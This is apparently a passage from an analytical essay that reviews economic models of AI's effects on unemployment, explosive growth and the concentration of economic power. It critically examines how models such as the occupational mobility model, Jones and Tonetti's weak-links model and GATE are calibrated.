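Here e_i is the occupation's current employment, p_i its score and L the labour force. For example, two occupations might have 100 people each, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Automation leaves 20 units of work in the first and 80 in the second. Sharing these 100 units among 200 people makes 40 jobs in the first and 160 in the second, each with half the old hours. The total number of jobs never changes. The team justifies this by noting that working hours have fallen a lot over the long run while unemployment has shown no trend.

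The change follows an S-shaped curve over 30 years, with most of it happening within about ten. Unemployment rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7% and later settles at 5.1%. In a version of the model where every worker can apply for any job equally easily, unemployment rises only from 4.1% to 4.7%. Limits on movement between occupations therefore more than double the increase, from 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. In a labour force of 150 million, 1.4 points is about 2 million people.

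### How much depends on the total number of jobs

The team also tried a second set of scores, by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, for how suitable each occupation is for machine learning. This scenario caused no noticeable change in total unemployment, because most occupations have similar scores in this set. If every score were the same, the factor (1 − p) in the formula would cancel and no jobs would move. Even if machines took over 90% of the hours in every occupation, unemployment in the model would be the same as before, with a very short working week.

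A fall in the total number of jobs has a much larger effect. In the version where anyone can take any job, two conditions fix long-run unemployment *u* and vacancies *v*, both as shares of the labour force:

v (1 − exp(−u/v)) = 0.016 (1 − u)

(1 − u) + v = D − 0.025 (1 − u)

The first equation sets hires equal to job losses. In the second, D is the number of jobs employers want, as a share of the labour force, and the last term arises because vacancies open more slowly than people leave. Unemployment is 4.1% when D = 1, as in the simulation, and 8.8% when D = 0.95. Losing one job in twenty would add 4.7 points, over three times as much as the Frey and Osborne scenario, even though the Frey and Osborne scores put about half of American jobs at some risk.

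*Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), the team's preprint, includes runs in which total demand for labour rises or falls by 5%. When it falls, unemployment is higher than in the main scenario, and even occupations with low automation scores suffer considerably. But the 5% is an input, and nothing in the model determines how many jobs automation destroys or creates.

### Measured, fitted and assumed

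The preprint explains where each input comes from:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in each occupation | 464 figures | 2016 employment data |
| Moves between occupations | A table of 464 by 464 | Monthly household surveys, 2010 to 2017 |
| Chance that a job-changer stays in her occupation | 0.55 | Calculated from the share of workers who change occupation in a year |
| Job-loss rate per step | 1.6% | Fitted to the Beveridge curve |
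| Vacancy rate per step | 1.2% | Fitted to the Beveridge curve |
| Length of a step | 6.75 weeks | Fitted to the Beveridge curve |
| Speed at which employers adjust | 0.16 | No data; ten times the job-loss rate |
| Automation scores | 0 to 1 | Judgement of experts or online raters, and an algorithm |
| Total number of jobs | Constant | Assumed |

To fit the model, the team made total demand for labour rise and fall in a smooth wave lasting 14.6 years, a length they chose by eye. They then searched for the job-loss rate, vacancy rate, step length and wave height that best reproduced the loop that American unemployment and vacancies traced from December 2007 to December 2018. The fitted job-loss rate is about 1% a month, the same as in the two-parameter model used throughout.

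In total, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues adjusted four numbers to fit one loop from one business cycle. The model reproduces the loop's anticlockwise direction, but the loop ran clockwise when they swapped the job-loss and vacancy rates. Because the direction depends on the fitted rates, the match is weak evidence for the model's structure, and they say they may be overfitting. When they set the two rates by a method that doesn't use the Beveridge curve, the unemployment figures changed, but the overall assessment of occupations held up.

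The 0.55 is less certain than it looks. The calculation starts from an estimate that 19% of American workers change occupation in a year, and assumes that only unemployed people do so:

r = (0.81^(1/7.7) + u − 1) / u

where 7.7 is the number of steps in a year. The team used average unemployment since 2000, 6%, which gives 0.55. The model's own starting rate of 5.3% would give 0.49. The adjustment speed, which has no data behind it, turns out to matter little. Doubling it barely changed the results, and values far below the one chosen produced unemployment above 15%, which the team considered unreasonable.

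### Recovering the parameters from the model's own output

In 2026, Lopes Alves and colleagues used neural posterior estimation to estimate three parameters of this model: the job-loss rate, the vacancy rate and the chance of staying in the same occupation. They had no real time series of the kind the method needed, so they ran the model with the 2021 values and treated the output as data. The trained network placed those values in its regions of highest probability, including in a version with all 464 American occupations.

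This is a recovery check like those described earlier. Passing it shows that the three parameters affect the model's output in distinguishable ways, with only weak correlations between them (0.24 at most in absolute value). But the artificial data were richer than the available American data. They covered 600 steps, or about 78 years, and contained employment, unemployment, vacancies and labour demand for each occupation, more than a million numbers. They also included a complete automation shock after 30 years. American statistics contain no such shock, and in 2021 del Rio-Chanona and colleagues noted that vacancy data by occupation were not publicly available.

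The test also can't show that the 2021 values describe the real labour market, because the researchers could have generated the data equally well from any other set of values. All three parameters describe ordinary turnover. The researchers took the automation scores as given and did not estimate the total number of jobs, which affects unemployment most.

They also compared summary statistics on a small market of ten occupations. One network received ten hand-picked statistics, such as averages and quartiles, and another learned its own. The learned statistics gave sharper estimates, but the ranges were too narrow. The hand-picked ones gave wider ranges that contained the true values about as often as they should. The team wanted to use records of individual job moves, which would give more information about mobility, but the computer ran out of memory.

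### AI systems that apply for jobs

Total employment can also be an outcome of the simulation. In Fofanah's *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), 300 people look for work at 25 firms, and from the 40th period AI systems apply for the same jobs. In each period some people leave their jobs, firms open or close positions, people and AI systems apply, and each firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant. A person finds openings with some friction and makes roughly one application, while an AI system sees every opening and applies to five firms.

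A firm also replaces an employee with an AI system if the wage saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of dismissal. With a human wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.7 and a dismissal cost of 2, the saving is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so the firm dismisses the employee. If the AI cost is 0.9, the saving is only 1.2 and the firm keeps the employee.

The number of positions depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Each firm starts with eight positions, and additional ones bring in less because the firm must cut its price to sell more. With an elasticity of 1.5, the twelfth position brings in 0.92, which is too little to pay a person but enough to pay for AI. With an elasticity of 8, it brings in 1.14, and the firm would gain by filling it with either.

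Fofanah ran each version with 30 random seeds, with and without AI:

| Assumption | Added unemployment, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Baseline: demand elasticity 2.0, AI at 70% of the human wage | 4.1 |
| Demand elasticity 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Demand elasticity 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Demand elasticity 8.0 | 0.3 |
| AI at 80% of the human wage | 7.0 |
| AI at the full human wage | 9.2 |
| Workers and vacancies meet half as easily | 3.4 |
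| Workers and vacancies meet twice as easily | 4.8 |
| Number of positions fixed | 23.7 |

The baseline's 95% interval of 3.5 to 4.6 reflects only the variation between random seeds. Changing the assumptions gives results from 0.3 to 23.7. The result also depends on when it is measured. In the baseline, the gap is 8.3 points when AI arrives, 2.9 halfway through the run and 4.5 at the end.

More expensive AI reduces human employment more in this model because cheap AI makes firms expand. They end up with 312 positions when AI costs 70% of the wage and 277 when it costs the same as a person. At equal cost, firms dismiss nobody, but AI still fills many of the openings, even when each system sends only one application per period. This is because it never loses out in screening and will accept any wage. These results depend on an unlimited supply of AI applicants and on wages that never fall.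 If people could undercut AI, or if AI were scarce, cheaper AI might reduce human employment more.

The simulated labour market is also unlike any real one in normal times. In the baseline, unemployment is about 32% with AI, which implies about 28% without AI. Fofanah calls the parameters stylised and says the results "put no numbers on real markets". The study is still useful as a sensitivity analysis because it identifies the demand elasticity as the number to measure. Economists can estimate how sales of a product respond to its price, and could start with industries where AI has already cut costs.

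Unlike these two models, agent-based macro models can let lost wages reduce what firms sell, because the same households earn the wages and buy the goods. Carvalho and Di Guilmi's *Technological unemployment and income inequality* (2020) simulates a stock-flow consistent economy with labour-saving technology and household debt. Unemployment caused by technology can destabilise this economy, and a rising profit share makes the damage from inequality worse. How much taxes and redistribution help depends strongly on the behaviour and institutions the model assumes. In Dawid and Neugart's *Effects of technological change and automation on industry structure and (wage-)inequality* (2023), firms reassign tasks between workers and machines, and the effects on output and wages depend on how easily new firms can enter the market. A modeller would have to measure this behaviour, these institutions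 and the ease of entry before using either model to forecast.

### What employment data show so far

The largest effects appear among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations, after allowing for firm-wide shocks, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The falls were concentrated where AI does the work instead of assisting with it, and employers adjusted mainly through headcount, with little change in pay.

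Graduates show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that for new graduates from the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from moves into lower-paying sectors.

Studies of broader groups find little sign of lost jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the overall difference in employment trends between occupations more and less exposed to AI as modest. In October 2026, Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*,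 found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

These findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford sample, so even if all of them worked in exposed occupations, a 16% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only 1.2%. If the employment rate fell by 5 points among the most exposed fifth of graduates and didn't change among the rest, the average for all graduates would fall by one point. In a survey of 3,000 recent graduates with 7% unemployment, the sampling error alone would be about half a point, so a one-point rise would be hard to detect.

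The cause of this pattern is less certain. Brookings' *Research on AI and the Labor Market Is Still in the First Inning* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. The payroll study partly answers this objection by comparing workers within the same firm and getting similar results without technology companies, but interest rates could still affect some occupations in a firm more than others. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, concludes that federal data can't yet settle whether AI is driving changes in the labour market. Many surveys ask firms only a yes-or-no question about AI, and nobody can link the answers to what happened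 to those firms' workers.

### Which parameters the data constrain

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. The most useful result for modellers is that people in those occupations take longer to find new jobs but aren't losing jobs any faster. In the two-parameter model, this means that the job-finding rate *f* has fallen and the job-loss rate *s* has not risen.

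The difference affects a model's predictions about long-term unemployment. Cutting *f* from 24% to 20% raises unemployment from 4% to 4.8%, and so does raising *s* from 1% to 1.2%. But in the first case 26% of the unemployed have been out of work for more than six months, compared with 19% in the second. A model therefore needs a second formula, in which AI lowers *f*, alongside the earlier one, in which AI adds dA to the job-loss rate. The evidence so far suggests that *d* is small, but it may not stay small, because employers may stop hiring before they start dismissing workers.

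The occupational mobility model represents reduced hiring poorly. However fast an occupation is shrinking, it still opens vacancies equal to 1.2% of its workforce in each step, or about 9% a year. Reduced hiring alone can therefore shrink it by only about 3% a year, and any faster decline requires dismissals. At the same job-loss rate, real employers could shrink an occupation by about 12% a year by replacing nobody. The model also has a fixed labour force in which everyone already has an occupation, so it leaves out new graduates, the group in which researchers have found some of the clearest effects.

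To fill this gap, modellers need records of hiring as well as job losses. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), for example, follows AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. Claimants generally need past earnings to qualify, so a graduate who never found a first job would not appear.

Pay changed little among payroll workers, which supports the assumption that wages respond slowly, at least for people who keep their jobs. But the Census result suggests that people who can't get the jobs they trained for accept lower-paid ones, and Fofanah's model can't represent this because its wages are fixed.

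### Exposure, movement and the number of jobs

Claims about who is exposed have the most support, but mainly as rankings. Exposure scores differ a lot, with Frey and Osborne's highest for low-paid occupations and the machine-learning scores showing little relation to pay. The mobility model predicts that limits on movement mostly hurt low-paid workers when it uses Frey and Osborne's scores, but not when it uses the machine-learning scores, so this prediction comes largely from the choice of scores. Modellers can now use records of how people use AI instead. In the Stanford data, employment trends follow the use of AI to automate work but not its use to assist people, so an exposure score that mixes the two will blur the effect.

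Claims about how slowly workers move are based on real records of job changes. The mobility model's best contribution is its comparison between occupations. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have Frey and Osborne scores of about 0.72, but in the simulation long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by 17% among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily into growing occupations. Childcare workers do worse than their low score suggests, because displaced workers from other occupations compete for their jobs. These comparisons are more credible than the 6.7% peak, which changes with the calibration.

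Even the rankings assume that people will move as they did between 2010 and 2017. If AI affected bookkeeping and payroll work together, a bookkeeper's most common move would lead to another shrinking occupation. The model can represent that, provided the scores are right. But its table of moves is fixed, so it can't represent new routes that open because AI makes unfamiliar work easier to learn. In *Beyond Efficiency*, del Rio-Chanona, Frank and colleagues argue that such models let governments simulate a policy before adopting it. The 2021 team did this for retraining by adding links between occupations that share work activities, and the simulated harm from automation fell. But the added links assume that retraining works, so the result shows where it would help most if it did. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest improving the calibration by simulating an earlier recession and comparing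 the changes in each occupation with the real ones, which could also test the underlying mechanism.

Nobody can yet calibrate a claim about how many jobs will be lost. The mobility model sets the number at zero, Fofanah's results depend on an unmeasured demand elasticity, and the equilibrium scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, with unemployment between 3.9% and 11.9%, depend on assumed values for 2030. The employment data describe an economy in which AI does perhaps 1% or 2% of the work. They are consistent with small total losses, but they don't show whether losses would stay small if AI did thirty times as much. A modeller can still calculate the effect of a given loss. If employers wanted 5% fewer workers and hours didn't adjust, unemployment would rise by nearly 5 percentage points even if everyone could move freely between occupations.

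## Claims about explosive growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary even more than forecasts of job losses. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists several. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects a modest boost. The bank Goldman Sachs estimates that widespread adoption could add 7% to world output over ten years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

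"Explosive growth" often means growth above 30% a year. A growth explosion, in the stricter sense, is growth that keeps accelerating until output in the model becomes infinite at some date. No real economy could reach infinite output, because energy, land or something else the model leaves out would run short first. The years before that date could still be very unlike the past.

### How ideas could produce more ideas

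The case for acceleration rests on a loop. New ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more research. If AI does the research, better technology also supplies more and better researchers, who produce more ideas. Economists usually describe the last step with the equation

dA/dt = ν R^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology (earlier it was AI's share of work), R is research input and ν is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra research adds. If it is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ sets how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A negative φ means ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

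Suppose AI does all the research and R rises one for one with A, so that doubling technology doubles research. Choosing units so that R = A, the growth rate g is

g = (dA/dt)/A = ν A^(λ + φ − 1)

If λ + φ is above 1, better technology raises the growth rate, which improves technology even faster. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is constant. If it is below 1, each round of this feedback is weaker than the last and growth fades.

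While people do the research, R can't rise with A in this way. It grows only at the rate n of the research workforce, and technology settles at a steady growth rate of λn/(1 − φ). This lets economists estimate the exponents from past data, as Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb did in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In the American economy as a whole, growth per researcher fell by about 5% a year while technology improved by less than 2% a year. With λ set to 1, the ratio of the two rates gives 1 − φ of about 3.1, so φ is about −2.1 and λ + φ is about −1.1, far below 1. With these exponents, growth under automated research would fall from 2% a year to about 0.6% after fifty years, if nothing else raised R.

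For computer chips, by contrast, the same study found that growth per researcher fell by about 7% a year while the number of transistors on a chip rose by about 35% a year, so 1 − φ is only about 0.2 and λ + φ is about 1.8. Chip progress stayed steady because people did the research and their number grew by only about 7% a year. If the research input had grown as fast as the chips improved, the equation's solution would have reached infinity in under four years.

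The available data don't settle whether AI software resembles chips. According to Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, language-model algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power used to train the leading models grows more than fourfold. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) measures the strength of the loop, which accelerates only if the ratio exceeds 1 (the same condition as λ + φ > 1). If computing power is the input that matters for software research, and it grew fourfold a year, the ratio is ln 2.5 / ln 4 = 0.66. If research staff are the input that matters, and their number grew 1.5-fold a year, the ratio is 2.3. Staff and computing power have risen together, so past progress doesn't show how much each contributed.

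Several weak loops can also add up to a strong one. Suppose better software and better chips each help with research on both, and each loop has a strength of 0.6. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but in this simple case their strengths add to 1.2, so together they do. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for such acceleration in a network of research sectors, including the economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, the paper's term for infinite output, within six years.

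A second route to fast growth requires no new ideas. Suppose machines could do every job, including building more machines, and each machine's annual output was worth as much as the machine cost. If owners reinvested half of that output and 5% of the machines wore out each year, the stock would grow at a steady 45% a year, without accelerating. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of advanced AI, conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research might not.

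### Two futures that look alike for fifty years

Write p for λ + φ and g0 for today's growth rate. If research input rises one for one with technology, the equation above implies that after t years

g = g0 / (1 − g0 (p − 1) t)

Starting from 2%, growth after fifty years is 2.1% if p = 1.05 and 1.9% if p = 0.95, and the first economy is only 5% larger than the second. But output in the first economy becomes infinite after 1,000 years, while growth in the second slowly falls towards zero.

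Ordinary fluctuations hide a gap that small. Suppose growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of two percentage points, roughly as American growth has. A trend line fitted to fifty years of data then gives an estimate of the change in growth over the period with a standard error of about one point, but the two paths differ by only 0.2 points. The gap would reach two standard errors after about 230 years. This is the weak identification described earlier, but here parameter values that fit the data almost equally well can imply either a finite economy or an infinite one.

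History is less informative than this example, because people did the research and R never rose one for one with A. Researchers who extend past trends therefore get very different answers depending on the period and the method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the economist William Nordhaus concluded from a set of diagnostic measures that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away. Robin Hanson fitted growth over much longer periods, and his results suggested explosive growth around the middle of this century.

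### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Even if AI produced ideas at an accelerating rate, economic output might not accelerate too. A drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs years of clinical trials. How much such tasks hold back the economy depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and unlimited amounts of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

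Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarce tasks weak links and calculate how much they matter. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If productivity becomes infinite at a share *s* of tasks, the gain in output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *s* is a third, roughly the share that goes to cognitive work, output rises by less than a fifth if σ = 0.3, rises by half if σ = 0.5, more than triples if σ = 0.75, and has no limit if σ = 1. Even when *s* is 95%, output would be multiplied by only 3.6 if σ = 0.3.

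Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model these are upper limits on σ, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks. They also point out that the number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, while computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. This is consistent with a σ below 1, in which case something that becomes very plentiful earns a smaller share of income. However, most of this history predates the boom in AI spending, and it concerns machines that did a limited range of tasks.

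Their full model puts the loop and the weak links together. Machines and people both get better at each task as ideas accumulate, and firms switch a task to machines once that is cheaper. Part of output pays for research, so automation speeds up the production of ideas too. The strength of the whole loop is

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θ_people + θ_machines × s_K/(1 − s_K))

The two θs are the percentages by which people and machines improve at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and s_K is capital's share of income. Φ plays the same role as p, and growth explodes when Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti calibrate it in two ways. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American private business since 1950. This gives Φ = 0.95. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry,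 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, which gives Φ = 2.06.

The first calibration is so close to the threshold that small changes in its inputs matter a great deal. Below the threshold, growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, set at 1%. That is 9% a year if Φ = 0.90, 19% if Φ = 0.95 and 49% if Φ = 0.98. Capital's share of income settles at 36% in this calibration. If it settled at 38% with the other numbers unchanged, Φ would be 1.01 and growth would be explosive. The observed share was 35% in 1950 and 42% in 2023.

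The pace of past automation, an important input, is also hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took over each one, a step they call "heroic". For private business, they put the automated share of tasks at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true rate were half their estimate, their approximate formula would give a Φ of about 0.6, and long-run growth would be about 1.3% a year instead of 19%.

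They also don't know whether people will always have to do some tasks, so they simulate three cases: people always do 3% of tasks, machines take over all tasks only in the limit, or machines take over all tasks by some date. In the first case, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the third, output becomes infinite. Under the private-business calibration, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and income in 2060 is only 13% above its trend. This calibration therefore gives a fairly firm forecast for the next few decades but almost no information about whether growth eventually explodes.

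### Agent-based models, and a simulation of China and the United States

No agent-based model appears to have produced a growth explosion from calibrated components. The Austrian-type forecasting models hold productivity constant, and the labour-market models described earlier do not represent research. Agent-based models of growth do exist. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) studies an established one, the Island Model, in which simulated firms search for better technologies by trial and error, in the tradition of the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. Its growth comes from many firms' decisions, but it was not built to represent AI that does research.

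Adding AI researchers to such a model would be easy, but the result would depend mainly on the rule for how research improves technology. Suppose a successful research project improves a firm's technology by 2%. Because the gain is a percentage, ideas never get harder to find, and φ is 1. If each firm can succeed at most once a year, growth can't exceed 2%, however much firms spend. If AI lets each firm run as many projects as it can afford, all with the same chance of success, λ is also 1, p is 2, and growth explodes. Imitation, bankruptcies and competition among the firms would change the timing, but the modeller's choice of rule would determine whether growth explodes. To do better, the modeller would have to make success harder as technology advances, at a rate taken from an outside empirical estimate of φ like the one by Bloom and colleagues.

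One study that looks like an agent-based calibration is Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, whose subtitle promises a "multi-agent economic simulation" of China and the United States. It contains no interacting agents. Its five models are formulas for a country's total output. In the fourth, people and AI systems produce separately:

Y = φ_H N^α [(1 − ω)R]^(1−α) + φ_A A^α [ωR(1 + δs)]^(1−α)

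N is the number of workers, A the number of AI systems, R the capital stock, and ω the part of it that AI uses. The exponent α is labour's share of income, φ_H and φ_A are the efficiencies of people and AI, and *s* is AI's capability, which follows a preset S-curve from 0 to 1. The parameter δ makes AI 20% more efficient when it matures. The number of AI systems rises linearly.

These inputs rule out explosive growth because there is no feedback loop in which output funds more or better AI systems. With the published Chinese values, total output in the fourth model rises by about 17% over twenty years, or 0.8% a year, well below China's actual growth. Qian and Liu report that growth with independent AI producers "far exceeds" growth in the human-only model, but output in the human-only model is constant.

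The calibration also gives AI an implausible role in the past. Qian and Liu first set human efficiency so that the formula matches GDP in 2010. They then apply that efficiency to 2019 and attribute all the GDP it doesn't explain to AI. By this method, AI produced about 40% of China's output and 30% of America's in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The unexplained part includes every improvement in education, management and ordinary technology during the decade. Other parameters come from distant proxies, such as a network effect estimated on LinkedIn data. Each number has a source, but the sources measure other things, so the model isn't calibrated in any useful sense.

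### GATE and other takeoff models

Researchers who forecast a rapid takeoff mostly use compact growth models with no individual agents. The most detailed is GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes in *GATE* (2025). A single imaginary planner, acting for one representative household, divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, computing equipment and AI research. The model then works in a loop:

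1. Spending on chips and on research into hardware and software raises the world's effective computing power.
2. More computing power for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more power for running AI supplies more "digital workers" to do them.
3. Digital workers, people and capital together produce output.
4. The planner invests part of that output in more AI.

GATE leaves out general growth of ideas outside AI, partly because including it would make growth hyperbolic for many parameter values, and the planner can't sensibly compare plans whose future consumption is infinite. GATE's fast growth therefore comes mainly from the rapid multiplication of digital workers.

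Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, tested how sensitive the results are. With the default parameters, the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With these frictions, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and above 30% around full automation.

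GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks explains part of the difference from Jones and Tonetti. Its substitution parameter of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity (σ) of about 0.61, twice their value. In their formula, making a third of the economy infinitely productive then raises output by 87% instead of less than 20%. Potlogea and Ho say that even much tighter bottlenecks usually fail to prevent a large acceleration in GATE. This is plausible because every task in GATE eventually becomes automatable, so no bottleneck is permanent.

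| Model and version | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | Machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people | Growth near 10% by 2040; infinite output before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks |
| Potlogea and Ho, GATE default | No added frictions | Growth above 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks |
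| Potlogea and Ho, GATE with three frictions | Weaker incentives, uncertainty, no movement between tasks | Growth of 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of work elsewhere | Infinite output within six years |

GATE's predictions that can be checked early are poor. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, faster than the 15.4% for 2030 in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues. Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. The same run puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, when the largest announced commitments were around $500 billion. Two of the frictions lower the share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. The model could equally be overstating the return, and they accept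 that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

Other checks aren't possible yet because GATE has no prices, wages or interest rates, which its builders acknowledge could have helped them test it. Epoch AI also warns in its documentation that the program's search for the best plan can go wrong for some parameter values, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result survives. It describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, not as its own expectations.

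Some takeoff models forecast AI progress rather than economic output. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60% chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, more than three years of progress at today's pace would happen within one year. The result depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how fast the returns to software research diminish, and how close software already is to its physical limits. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These probabilities are judgements about inputs that nobody has measured well. A software explosion could also happen while GDP barely changed, if the tasks that AI couldn't do remained scarce.

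### The case for and the case against

The best argument for taking an explosion seriously is that steady growth in the past is weak evidence against it. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, yet he considers an acceleration distinctly possible. Throughout that period people did the research, and their number couldn't rise in step with technology, a limit that fully automated research would remove. The agreement between different models is also some evidence that an explosion is possible. Jones and Tonetti set out to show how weak links slow growth, but growth in their model still explodes if machines eventually take over every task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches runaway growth by a different route, in which data from production helps firms automate more tasks. Data or capital alone gives only finite growth in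 that model, but together each keeps increasing the other without limit.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these models share the assumption that machines can eventually do nearly everything. When people keep an essential 3% of tasks, growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulation falls back to 0.5%. The economy-wide estimate of λ + φ is also far below 1, so the loop requires either much better returns in AI research than elsewhere or a large contribution from capital. Jones also points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

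Critics reply that computers automated only some tasks, and that AI may soon do the rest. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to whether weak links will remain a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Calibrating σ more precisely wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks.

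Potlogea and Ho argue for moderate confidence, saying it is hard to defend a probability below 1% or above 99% that growth will exceed 30% a year this century. That is reasonable, but the calibrated models can't narrow the range much further. Potlogea and Ho also warn that adding bottlenecks to GATE until its results look sensible risks building in the answer the modelers wanted. An agent-based version would carry the same risk, with more frictions to choose from.

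The fastest versions can be tested soon. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry calibration puts growth at 4.2% a year in 2020, its first year, which is already about twice the American average, and at more than 6% by 2030. If growth is still near 2% in 2030, that version will have failed. Evidence on the research loop may come earlier, because AI laboratories increasingly use AI in their own research. If AI takes over most of that work and algorithmic efficiency still improves only about 2.5-fold a year, the software loop is probably too weak to sustain an explosion by itself.

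## Claims about the concentration of economic power

A correct growth forecast still wouldn't show who would own the larger economy. People who warn that AI will concentrate economic power may mean that the richest households will own a larger share of wealth, that a few companies will dominate their markets and raise prices, that a few people or countries will own AI and its hardware, or that rich owners will gain influence over governments. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. A falling labour share, as in the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, doesn't establish any of them either, because the capital income could go to millions of pension savers.

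Wealth and top incomes have the best data, though the sources disagree. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) attributes between 30% and 70% of recent American income growth at the very top to income from capital. The lower figure comes from tax records and the higher one from a dataset that adds estimates of income missing from tax returns.

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A market with a hundred equal firms scores 100 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The score depends on how the market is defined. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites a finding that national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. It also notes that a firm can win a large share by being efficient. Markups, the gap between price and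 the cost of one more unit, are a closer measure of market power, but firms don't publish that cost. One well-known estimate puts the average American markup at 21% in 1980 and 61% in 2016. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) warns that such estimates combine profits from blocked competition with fixed costs, economies of scale and the rewards of innovation.

Data on who owns AI are thinner, so modellers often choose the ownership figures themselves. In the equilibrium model of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, one parameter sets the share of automation profits that reaches domestic households. The paper uses American stock ownership as a proxy for this parameter, and its rough diagnostic places today's economy near the boundary between scenarios where automation lowers consumption and those where it raises it.

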